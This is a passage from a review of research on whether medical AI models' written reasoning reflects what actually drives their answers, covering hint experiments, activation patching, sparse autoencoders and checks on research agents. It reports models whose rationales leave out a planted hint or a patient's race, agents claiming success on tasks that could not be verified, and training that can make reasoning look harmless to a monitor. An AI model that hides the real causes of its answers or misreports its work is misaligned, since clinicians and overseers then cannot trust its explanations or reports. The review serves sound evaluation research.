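Following the hint can be reasonable, since a model trained to follow instructions may treat a statement about the correct answer as reliable information from the user. The explanation is unfaithful if the model followed the hint but didn't mention it. The researchers detected mentions with a program that searched for phrases such as "based on the hint". The program agreed with human readers on the sample they checked, but it could have missed subtle mentions. The prompt also limited explanations to two to four sentences, and a model with more room might have mentioned the hint more often.

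Real charts can contain similar hints, such as a suspected diagnosis in a referral letter or a dose in an old discharge summary. If an agent copies that dose and then explains it with a kidney-function calculation, a doctor could mistake the calculation for an independent check. The experiment used only blunt hints in exam questions, so it doesn't show how often this happens with subtler ones.

*MedOmni-45°* (2025), by Ji and colleagues, tested seven models with seven kinds of misleading hint. It counted a chain of thought as faithful if the model openly acknowledged the hint there. Two kinds of hint (structured meta-hints and prior-response conditioning) lowered average faithfulness to below 10%. QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, scored as high as 84%. Because faithfulness varied so much, a result for one model or kind of hint is weak evidence about another.

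*MedOmni-45°* also scored how well models resisted misleading hints. On its fact-recall questions, models that resisted the hints better tended to acknowledge them less (correlation −0.72), but with at most seven models, this is weak evidence of a trade-off. One model, o4-mini-high, resisted hints well but often wrote out no reasoning, so the benchmark could not score its faithfulness.

### What physicians and laypeople noticed

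In their final experiment, Afolabi and colleagues had the same three models each answer 30 questions that members of the public had posted to a medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote it.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
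| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT-5's answers. Afolabi and colleagues report that laypeople barely distinguished between the models. Laypeople did rate the two similarly for trustworthiness (3.98 for ChatGPT-5 and 3.91 for Claude), but they saw a clear difference in the extent to which each model gave them steps to take. Raters within each group agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.5 even after averaging over the raters.

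The paper calls the physicians' ratings measures of faithfulness, but they measure accuracy and plausibility. The prompt asked for a short answer without unnecessary detail, so there was often little reasoning to assess. The ratings for logical consistency were almost the same for all three models, although Claude had acknowledged half of its wrong hints and the other two had acknowledged none. The ratings and the hint results come from different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people judge how convincing an explanation is. Only trials can show whether such explanations change doctors' decisions.

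### Removing the right option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the answer options in 100 MedQA questions but kept the patient cases the same. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. The researchers argue that a model that works out its answer from the facts of the case should choose the new option when that answer is missing.

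All six models did worse on the altered questions. The only two designed to reason at length before answering lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the paper's text and table disagree about which model lost how much.

The experiment shows that these models relied partly on seeing a familiar answer in the list. Bedi and colleagues interpret this as pattern matching in place of reasoning, but the altered questions are also harder. To choose "none of the other answers", a test-taker has to confidently reject every alternative, whereas the original question only requires picking the best one. Many medical questions ask for the best next step, and the second-best step may be defensible. The researchers didn't test doctors on the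 altered questions, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the added difficulty.

The researchers told the models to reason step by step but scored only their final answers, so the result is evidence about how robust the answers are. Testing faithfulness would require reading the rationales for the wrong choices and checking, for instance, whether a model had named the missing answer and then chosen something else.

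### Changing one fact about the patient

For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), specialists in obstetrics, gynaecology and paediatrics wrote 217 pairs of short stories in the words of a patient or parent. The second story in each pair changes only the details needed to make a different diagnosis correct, such as a symptom, a risk factor or the timing.

The main measure is the bias trap rate, the share of correctly diagnosed original stories whose altered versions the model got wrong. The rate was 50.4% for GLM-5, 25.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25.6% for GPT-5.4. Claude diagnosed 82.0% of the original stories correctly but got both stories right in only 60.8% of pairs. A hospital that tested Claude only on the originals would overestimate how well it responds to the details that matter.

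Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the failures to diagnostic fixation, which means repeating the original diagnosis for the altered story. But the bias trap rate counts any wrong answer to the altered story. They took the measure from *MedEinst* (2026), a similar benchmark covering 49 diseases, which defines the effect only as repeating the original diagnosis.

The published counts for GPT-4o, run with a search method that the researchers designed, suggest that fixation may not be the main cause:

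| | Altered story right | Altered story wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story right | 107 | 60 | 36% |
| Original story wrong | 32 | 18 | 36% |

GPT-4o failed the altered story equally often whether or not it had diagnosed the original correctly. If it had got the originals right by defaulting to a typical diagnosis, it should have done worse on the altered stories in those pairs. But general ability could hide this effect, because a model that knows a topic well tends to get both stories right, and the bias trap rate can't separate the two effects. Counting how often the wrong answer was the original diagnosis would show whether the model was defaulting.

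The benchmark also exposed a problem for agents with search tools. The two stories in a pair are so alike that an ordinary search returns nearly the same passages for both and may miss evidence about the changed detail. The paper's own method extracts the clinical facts from a story and searches again for any that the retrieved passages don't cover. It also gives the model instructions on how to reason about the case. The method reduced Claude's bias trap rate from 25.8% to 20.3%, a difference of about ten pairs. In a separate test on GPT-4o, the instructions lowered the rate by 1.4 points and the extra searches by another 2.1.

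Adewuyi and colleagues scored only the diagnoses in the paired test, so a model can pass it and still misreport its reasons. If the altered detail is a fever, a stricter test would check that the diagnosis changed and that the model cited the fever in its new rationale.

### Separating the scan from the rationale

When a model looks at a medical image, writes a rationale and then decides, the image can affect the decision directly or by changing the rationale. In *A Rationale-Conditioned Image-Contrast Audit of OCT Dependence in Vision-Language Models*, Jang, Jo and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the direct effect of OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section.

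The task was to predict whether a patient continued or stopped injections for leaking blood vessels in the eye. Each model looked at the real scan and wrote a rationale. The researchers then calculated the probability it gave to "continue" under two conditions, with the same rationale in both:

direct effect = score (real scan, rationale from real scan) − score (grey image, rationale from real scan)

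If a model gives "continue" a score of 0.70 with the real scan and 0.65 with a plain grey image, the direct effect is 0.05. The researchers then used the AUC to test whether this difference was larger for patients who did continue. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who continued has a larger difference than a randomly chosen patient who stopped, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

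The study used 69 eyes to test 22 combinations of three models and various kinds of extra training. In 21 of them, the confidence interval for the AUC included 0.5, which is chance level. In the other, the scan shifted the decision in the wrong direction (AUC 0.354). A simple statistical model that used only five facts, such as age and visual acuity, reached an AUC of 0.731.

Jang and colleagues explain that the test can't show that the models didn't use the scans. A perfectly faithful model would put all the information it used from the scan into its rationale and then base its answer on the rationale alone, so the direct effect would be zero. On another task, two of the models did respond to the scans, identifying a kind of bulge under the retina with up to 93% balanced accuracy. Their balanced accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when the researchers substituted the grey image.

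When the researchers inserted a statement of the decision into the rationale, the final score moved in the stated direction for every eye and every model. This shows that the models respond to what is written just before they decide, though an explicit statement of the decision influences them much more strongly than a description of fluid in the retina does.

To measure both routes, researchers would need to test four conditions, pairing a real or grey image with a rationale written from either one. Jang and colleagues propose this for future work, but with scans from other patients replacing the grey image, because the grey image is unlike anything in the models' training data. The experiment would also need models that are good at the task. Without extra training, one of the three models, RetinaVLM, had an AUC of only 0.33 even with the real scan, so there was little correct use of the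 image to detect.

### Patient traits, free text and tools

A patient's identity can also act as an irrelevant cue. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) used pairs of questions that differed only in who the patient was. Graders thought the answers should be the same in 91% of cases. They found bias in 26% of the models' responses when all their judgements were pooled, 15% when a majority of graders had to agree, and 57% when one grader was enough. The most common concern was that a model might withhold care from one of the patients.

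These figures suggest that identity affected the answers. They would also test faithfulness if researchers recorded whether each rationale mentioned the patient's identity. If a model recommends less treatment for one of two equally frail patients and cites only frailty, it has left out part of what caused its answer.

In a non-exhaustive search, Jiang and colleagues found only one medical study that tests stated reasons by removing pieces of evidence, by Afolabi's group, and none that does so for free-text answers about long patient records. They suggest changing a test result several documents back in a record and checking whether the list of possible diagnoses also changes. Free text makes the comparison harder because two differently worded lists may mean the same thing, so someone has to decide what counts as a change.

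Chatrath and colleagues ran a related test on agents with tools. They removed the library of guidelines and saw no significant change in accuracy. A more precise test would change a single tool result, such as the creatinine, before it reaches the model and leave the rest of the chart alone. The agent might then make different searches, so the researcher would have to compare whole runs as well as final answers. The new value also has to fit the rest of the chart. If the chart includes a note that the patient's kidneys are failing, the agent may reasonably distrust the altered result.

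### Judging one rationale at a time

A doctor with one patient wants to know whether a particular rationale is faithful, which an average over 100 questions doesn't show. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful rationales case by case, using more than 1,000 chains of thought by four smaller models on logic, mathematics, factual questions and biology. Two annotators labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, and marked 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers (23%) as unfaithful.

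Some of the methods delete steps from the reasoning chain, insert mistakes or make the model answer early. Others ask a judge model to read the chain. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for detecting unfaithful chains on the biology questions.

| Model that wrote the chain | Random guess | Inserting mistakes | Removing steps | Judge reads whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8 | 51.6 | 37.0 | 79.2 |
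| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.8 | 53.8 | 20.0 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.5 | 15.4 | 13.2 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 42.5 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that judge models do best overall and that perturbations work only when they change a step the answer depends on. Inserting mistakes worked better in mathematics, where each step usually needs the one before. In biology, all five perturbation methods beat the judge on Gemini's reasoning chains, so the results there are less consistent than the overall conclusion suggests.

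The labels are a more serious problem. The annotators couldn't observe what caused an answer, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or an explanation that considers only evidence for the chosen answer. A judge model that reads the same text for the same signs will agree with the annotators more than a test that measures something else. So the benchmark can't show which method comes closest to detecting faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. Shen and colleagues plan to compare their labels with evidence from inside the models.

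*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses perturbation to make a judge better at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. A program splits a chain of thought and has a model write a second ending with a deliberate flaw. The judge then chooses which ending follows better from the shared beginning. If it picks the original in 8 of 10 comparisons, the chain scores 0.8. The program multiplies this by the model's confidence that the chain leads to the right answer, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a final score of 0.72. Selecting chains by final score raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 78.7% to 86.6%, although most gains on other tasks were smaller.

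Sun and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and common-sense questions. They call the result faithfulness, but it measures whether the steps follow from one another. So a chain of reasoning written to justify a copied answer could score well if it was logically consistent.

For an agent that claims to have followed a formula, a hospital can run a more direct test. For the 78-year-old woman, the Cockcroft–Gault estimate crosses 50 at a creatinine of about 0.88. The hospital can rerun the case several times at each of a range of values and note where the dose changes:

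| Where the dose changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 0.88 | The agent uses the formula correctly |
| About 1.03 | It omits the factor for women |
| Some other value, such as the top of the laboratory's normal range | It uses a rule of thumb and not the formula it cites |
| Nowhere | The creatinine does not affect the dose |

Even if the answer changes at exactly 0.88, this shows only that the agent behaves as if it used the formula. Tracing the calculation inside the model would require methods such as activation patching, which replaces some of the model's internal values during a run. Most diagnoses also lack a formula that predicts where the answer should change, so a clinician would first have to decide which findings should matter and by how much.

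## Model internals and the argument over readable reasoning

When an agent writes out its reasoning, a doctor can read and question it, whether or not that reasoning produced the answer. In April 2025, Hazem Zohny argued in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* that this makes some medical AI more transparent, in some ways, than human doctors.

### The case for readable reasoning

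Zohny's example is AMIE, a Google system that talks with patients and plans their care over several visits. One part holds the conversation, and another decides what to do next. The second part sets out its concerns, the options and the factors it weighed, then justifies its recommendations from clinical guidelines. When it advised on a suspected pheochromocytoma, a rare hormone-producing tumour, it cited a numbered guideline from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. A doctor can check the advice against that guideline.

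Zohny calls this "reasoning transparency" and separates it from mechanistic transparency, which is insight into how a system computes its output. AMIE lacks mechanistic transparency, as do human doctors. Much of doctors' judgement rests on intuition and shortcuts they can't fully describe, and patients trust them because of their training, professional norms and willingness to explain themselves. AMIE explains itself more consistently than most doctors, and in studies with simulated patients its plans followed guidelines more often.

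Zohny concedes that AMIE's visible deliberation may partly be justification written after the fact, so he suggests that AMIE's guideline citations may deserve more weight. A citation that a doctor can open is evidence that a guideline supports the recommendation, but it would be equally good evidence if AMIE had chosen the treatment first and found the guideline afterwards. So AMIE's recommendations may well be easier to check than a doctor's, but a reader still doesn't know why AMIE made them.

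### Four conditions for an explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives four conditions that a chain of thought would have to meet to explain an answer. The antibiotic case can illustrate them.

| Condition | What it requires | How the dosing agent could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each stated step affects the answer | It writes that the clearance is 37, but still answers 500 mg if someone changes that line to 73 |
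| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the stated reasoning | It copies 500 mg from an old letter, then writes out a kidney calculation |
| Completeness | The text discloses every critical cause | It uses the creatinine, as stated, but also lowers the dose for age without mentioning it |
| Soundness | The reasoning meets the proper standards, such as logic | It leaves out the factor for women and reports the faulty calculation exactly |

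A simplified account can be complete without describing every internal operation, as long as it includes the causes that mattered and correctly describes how they fit together.

Soundness does not fit well among the four conditions for faithfulness, because an accurate report of bad reasoning is still faithful. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. It is clearer to judge faithfulness by the other three and treat soundness separately, as whether the steps are correct.

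They also measured how often researchers rely on the chain of thought as an explanation. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers that mention chain of thought in their abstracts, and 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the chain of thought didn't reflect the model's computation. Among medical papers, the share was 40% (14 of 35). They added manual checks for the medical papers, but with so few of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to over half.

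A model's text can differ from its computation because the model does many things in parallel but writes a single sequence of steps. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

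Parallel routes also complicate the test for causal relevance. As in the redaction experiments, removing a step may leave the answer unchanged because the model can reach it by another route. Barez and colleagues count such a step as irrelevant, which seems too strict if the step contributed to the original answer.

### Whether faithfulness asks too much

Human doctors rationalise too, so it may seem unfair to hold a machine to a standard that people don't meet. Barez and colleagues give three answers:

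- In critical fields, people can test human reasons against documents and other direct evidence.
- People don't normally learn to separate their words from their thoughts, whereas training can teach a model to keep an objective out of its written reasoning.
- Nobody may inspect a doctor's brain at will, but researchers may inspect a model.

The point about training is the most persuasive. If developers reward a model for reasoning that a monitor approves of, its written reasoning can start to look harmless while its behaviour stays the same, and medical training has no close equivalent. The point about documents is weaker, because a doctor can also compare an agent's claims with the chart. That point is an argument for checking, which Zohny also wants.

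A rationale can be useful even if it is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it from textbook knowledge. The explanation still helps a doctor verify the diagnosis. They worry that it also encourages too much trust and hides errors that would show up only in the model's actual computation.

That worry matters little for the antibiotic dose, which a pharmacist can recalculate. It matters more when two diseases both fit a patient's symptoms and the agent gives four true reasons for choosing one. If a phrase in the referral letter actually determined the choice, checking the four reasons won't reveal that, and the next misleading letter may lead the agent to choose the wrong disease.

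Some researchers reply that on hard problems the chain of thought must reflect the model's actual reasoning, because the model can't reach the answer without writing it. Barez and colleagues accept that this may be true of some tasks and want each task judged separately. But better answers after more writing don't prove that the meaning of the writing helped, because in some experiments models solved more problems when they could produce filler, such as rows of dots, before answering.

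Tool logs offer a different way to see how a system reached its findings. Michael Moor of ETH Zurich argues for them in an interview with ReachMD about RadAgent, a research system that analyses chest CT scans by calling other programs. RadAgent drafts a report, works through a checklist and updates a list of findings at every step. In one example, the log shows that fluid around the lung was first listed when a disease classifier reported it, so a radiologist can see which program the finding came from.

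Like any tool log, this one reliably records the agent's calls but doesn't show why the agent made them or accepted the results. The classifier's computation also stays hidden. Moor himself describes the initial draft, which an image-reading model writes, as a complete black box. He reports that when a planted hint changed RadAgent's findings, the agent named the hint as the cause about 37% of the time, compared with 0% for an ordinary image-reading model. He rightly calls that a large improvement, but in most cases the agent still gave the wrong source for its finding.

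### Which text the doctor gets to read

Models that reason at length produce a chain of thought and then a shorter response for the user. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared the two on exam-style medical questions with an added misleading sentence. The sentence either made a false clinical claim or asserted that a wrong option was correct. The chain of thought mentioned the misleading sentence far more often than the response did.

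They then had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for decisions that the sentence had corrupted. It caught 78% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, when it had an open model's full chain of thought and guidance on what corruption looks like. It never caught more than 32% from responses alone. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full chain of thought, so a hospital that uses one usually has only the less informative text. Zohny's argument is so far stronger for open models than for most of the products a hospital would buy. Developers have also reported during 2026 that the chain of thought is becoming less dependable for monitoring.

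A chain of thought can carry the influence of the misleading sentence without ever mentioning it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains that didn't mention the sentence, all written by a small open model, R1-14B, and all ending in the planted answer. They cut each chain at regular points, attached the beginning to a copy of the question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any shift towards the planted answer therefore had to come from the reasoning already written.

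With false clinical claims, the planted answer typically reached a probability of one half about 35% of the way through the chain, compared with 72% for bare assertions. The later rise may partly reflect models' tendency to commit to an answer near the end, which the researchers couldn't rule out because they had no matching chains from clean questions. Still, these chains did affect the answer. They are incomplete because they leave out where the idea came from, but they would have passed a test that checked only whether the text influenced the answer.

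### How activation patching works

Researchers can apply the same logic inside the model. A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list through a series of layers before producing the next piece. Anyone with the model's files can read and overwrite these numbers while the model runs.

Take a man and a woman who are both 78, weigh 60 kg and have a creatinine of 1.0. The Cockcroft–Gault formula gives the man a clearance of 52 and the woman 44, so he should get 1,000 mg of the antibiotic and she should get 500 mg. Suppose a model answers both cases correctly without writing out any steps. To find out where the patient's sex enters its decision, a researcher would:

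1. Run the man's case and save the activation at every layer for each piece of text.
2. Run the woman's case and note the probability of the answer "1,000 mg", say 10%.
3. Run the woman's case again, but at one layer replace the activation for the word "woman" with the one saved for "man", and let the computation continue.
4. Note the new probability of "1,000 mg", say 82%.
5. Repeat the swap at other layers and words to see where it moves the answer.

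One common score is the share of the possible increase that the swap achieved:

score = (probability after − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

Here it is (0.82 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or 0.8. The written case still describes a woman, so the change must come from the swapped activation. A good control is to swap in an activation from another woman of the same age, which should have almost no effect.

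Changing the word in the chart and rerunning the model would also show that sex affects the dose, but patching shows where the information is in the model and whether the model uses it at that point. However, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of models that read computer code, warns that patching results can depend on the researcher's choice of prompts, component size and measure of success.

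A written chain of thought makes activation patching harder to use. Once the agent has written "clearance is 44", it can read the number from the text, so swapping the activation for "woman" may no longer change the dose. Dura (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, argues that patching a single position is insufficient because the effects spread over many words. Dura's method follows these effects across the whole chain.

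### Patient sex and race inside a model

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used patching on OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. When asked to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, the model made 94% of them women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. The researchers took the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted it where the model was processing the name of the disease.

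Layer 18, near the middle of the model, mattered most for the patient's sex. Inserting the activation at its normal strength didn't reliably change it, but doubling the strength made every invented patient a man. An activation taken from the words "prostate cancer" had the same effect. Race was harder to change. It depended on both early and middle layers, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one.

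The researchers then tried two clinical tasks. They removed signs of sex from 1,000 real hospital summaries of women with anxiety, assigned a sex by patching, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for patients it was made to treat as women. In a similar test of race, it answered yes 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for white ones. Both gaps varied widely with the wording of the question. In a diagnosis task, patching sex shifted the average rank of the correct disease by 0.24 places and patching race shifted it by 0.08, but the researchers used only one case for each.

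These experiments show that inserting a patient's sex or race into the model's activations can change its output. They are weaker evidence of how strongly the model uses this information without intervention, because the researchers doubled the inserted activation. For depression risk, they found a difference in the same direction when they stated the patient's sex or race instead.

### Sparse autoencoders and an unstated cause

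Patching requires a researcher to choose a trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that breaks an activation down into a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used lists of about 16,000 features for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

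Researchers looked for features inside language models that predicted from a hospital discharge summary whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The most predictive feature in each model responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

Next they turned this feature up while the model read 500 other summaries and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The prompt required the model to state the patient's race and then give its reasoning, but none of the reasoning mentioned race. In one example, the model cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medicine.

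This is the clearest medical evidence of an internal cause that the rationale left out, because the researchers manipulated the cause directly. The size of the effect is less informative, because they chose the strength of the intervention to get a high rate of yes answers while keeping the text fluent. The 80 points is therefore roughly what the feature can do under strong intervention, and its influence in ordinary use may be much smaller.

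Switching off race features helped only on the simplest task. Without any intervention, 88% of the patients the smaller model invented with cocaine abuse were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. On more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether a patient needs pain relief, switching off all the race features changed the balance between yes and no answers by less than 3%. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap between Black and white patients in four of five tests. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that on harder tasks race becomes entangled with legitimate clinical concepts, so removing it would damage those concepts too.

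Other groups are trying internal methods for different clinical purposes. *CRAFT* (2026) adjusts circuits linked to over-commitment in models that read medical images, so that the models abstain more readily. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) steers a model away from misleading features when it classifies clinical text. This reduces the resulting errors but doesn't eliminate them.

### The claim that no clinical study exists

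In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported finding no clinical study that performs causal mediation analysis on a model's internal representations or measures how far its internal reasoning diverges from what it writes. They concluded that such research exists only outside medicine. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), a study of how models keep track of people and things in a text, treats the term as another name for activation patching.

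By that definition, the claim is wrong. In February 2025, Ahsan and colleagues patched internal activations and measured the effect on clinical judgements. In November 2025, Ahsan and Wallace changed an internal feature and compared the effect with the model's stated reasons. Jiang and colleagues could easily have missed both papers, because only one reviewer screened the sources and they kept no complete search log.

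They would be partly right under a stricter definition, one that counts only studies measuring how much of a trait's normal effect passes through a particular activation. Inserting a double-strength activation doesn't measure that. Linzmayer and Elhadad come closer to meeting this definition, but they studied the written reasoning rather than the activations.

### What internal evidence leaves out

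A hospital can't do any of this to a closed model, because only the developer has access to the activations. The systems that led the record audits, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, are closed. The two studies of race and sex used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on short, single-step tasks, so neither tested an agent that makes dozens of tool calls. However, Ahsan and Wallace found features with similar associations in a larger open model, gpt-oss-20b.

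Examining a model's internals also gives only a partial view of its computation. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a paper on their use in medicine, explains that each autoencoder describes a single layer, so researchers have to train a separate one for every layer they want to study. The result is a list of concepts at certain points, not an account of the whole computation. The labels given to these concepts can also mislead. A public database described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but on hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements.

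Researchers can still test closed models by changing details about the patient and comparing the answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) does this with short pain cases that differ only in the patient's race and sex, and it tests both commercial and open models. A hospital could run the same kind of test on its own agent, without the developer's help, before using it to recommend pain relief.

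## Re-checking the claims of biomedical research agents

Scientists usually have time to check a research agent's claims without relying on its rationale. In the invented study of the halved antibiotic dose, they could rerun the code, read the cited papers or run a trial.

Most such checks require a record of the agent's work, such as its code, data and execution traces. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems, most of them built for machine-learning research. Code was available for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a particular run were available for only 38%. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, could not audit 92 of 188 code repositories from agent-run machine-learning research, usually because a dataset or trained model was missing. The problem is probably worse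 in medicine, because patient records are harder to share than most machine-learning data.

Checking an agent's result requires reading its code as well as rerunning it, because a script that prints a result the agent typed in will reproduce that result every time. ReAgent, the auditing program in *Beyond the Text*, therefore compares a paper's claims with its code before running any experiments.

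### Kosmos and its cited statements

Kosmos is a research agent that Edison Scientific released in November 2025 (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and Kosmos runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. It adds summaries of the results to a shared store of information, which it uses to choose the next tasks. An average run produces 42,000 lines of code and covers 1,500 papers. At the end of the run, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to a notebook, a file containing the analysis code and its output.

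To measure accuracy, the developers took 102 statements from three reports and had expert scientists mark each one as supported or refuted. The method depended on the type of statement. (The counts in this table follow from the published percentages and the total of 102.)

| Type of statement | What the expert did | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the same dataset independently | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
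| Literature | Searched for published support | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the inference was reasonable, assuming the reported results were correct | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

In one refuted data statement, Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between a type of membrane fat and the molecule carnosine in mouse brains. The expert found only a weak, non-significant correlation and concluded that Kosmos had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice. In a refuted interpretation, Kosmos treated a small difference in membrane fats (31.0% in cooled mice, 30.0% in mice kept warm) as a sign of adaptation to cold. The untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%, and the expert saw no good evidence that the difference mattered.

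With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. But the low figure fits the evaluators' more general observation that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

Kosmos's developers describe the evaluators as independent, but the developers ran the evaluation themselves. They chose the three reports and wrote the marking instructions. When an expert marked a statement "unsure" because it was unclear or lacked information, the developers clarified it or supplied what was missing, then asked the expert to choose between supported and refuted. They don't report how often this happened. Someone reading an original report doesn't get these clarifications, so the 79.4% of statements rated as supported may overstate how many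 experts would support as written.

The experts also did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. This kept them from repeating Kosmos's analysis, but it means that the 79.4% measures whether the statements were true, not whether the cited sources supported them. Kosmos could score well with true statements that link to the wrong notebooks, so the citations need a separate test.

### How errors accumulate

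A scientific conclusion usually depends on several statements. If it needs five, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

The conclusion is then more likely than not to rest on at least one error, although a reader who checked a single statement would probably find it correct. Confirming one of the five statements raises the chance that all five are correct to only 41%, and confirming three raises it to 64%.

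Interpretations are riskier still, because the experts judged them assuming that the underlying results were right. At the measured rates, an interpretation of one data analysis has about a 49% chance (0.855 × 0.579) of being a reasonable inference from a correct result. According to Mitchener and colleagues, each discovery Kosmos describes contains about 25 claims, so a typical discovery would include about five errors.

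Real errors are often not independent. If Kosmos mixes up some of the mice, every statement that uses data from those mice may be wrong. When errors cluster like this, all five statements are more likely to be right than if errors were independent, but agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears. A scientist with limited time should first check whatever the other statements depend on, such as the code that matches measurements to animals.

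### Claims of success with no record

An agent may also report work that it didn't finish. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tested for this using agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The eight tasks were machine-learning tasks, such as loading a dataset or training a small model, and none involved biology.

In the first version, the agents were prompted to reflect on and criticise their own work, but no program checked their claims. They claimed success on all eight tasks, and Chen could verify none of them. In the second version, a program looked up each run in a separate logging system after it ended and checked whether it had finished and whether the required files existed. Two of the eight tasks failed this check. The full system, EviBound, also required a valid list of the expected evidence before a task could start. It blocked one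 badly specified task at that stage and verified the other seven.

The first version did not require agents to log their work, and a task with no record counts as unverified whether or not the agent did it. The first result, which Chen calls 100% hallucination, therefore doesn't show that all eight claims were false. It does show that asking a model to criticise itself is no substitute for requiring evidence. Eight tasks are too few to support the broader claim that this design eliminates false claims.

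EviBound's check is also narrow. It confirms that files exist and, if the task specifies a measurement, that the value falls within an allowed range. An agent could pass this check while reporting the wrong number from the correct file.

### Real numbers from the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) studied this kind of error using *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent studies in fields such as quantum computing, materials science and machine learning for science. The benchmark includes no biology, but the same error could occur in any paper that reports numbers from code.

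The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, comparing each with the agent's result files. 211 were reported results rather than settings, and 53 of those lacked support. Only 6 of the 53 had no source in the files, while the other 47 were values from the files attached to the wrong quantity. For example, one paper gave a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported a result of 1.57 that appeared in the files only as the number of seconds a step had taken.

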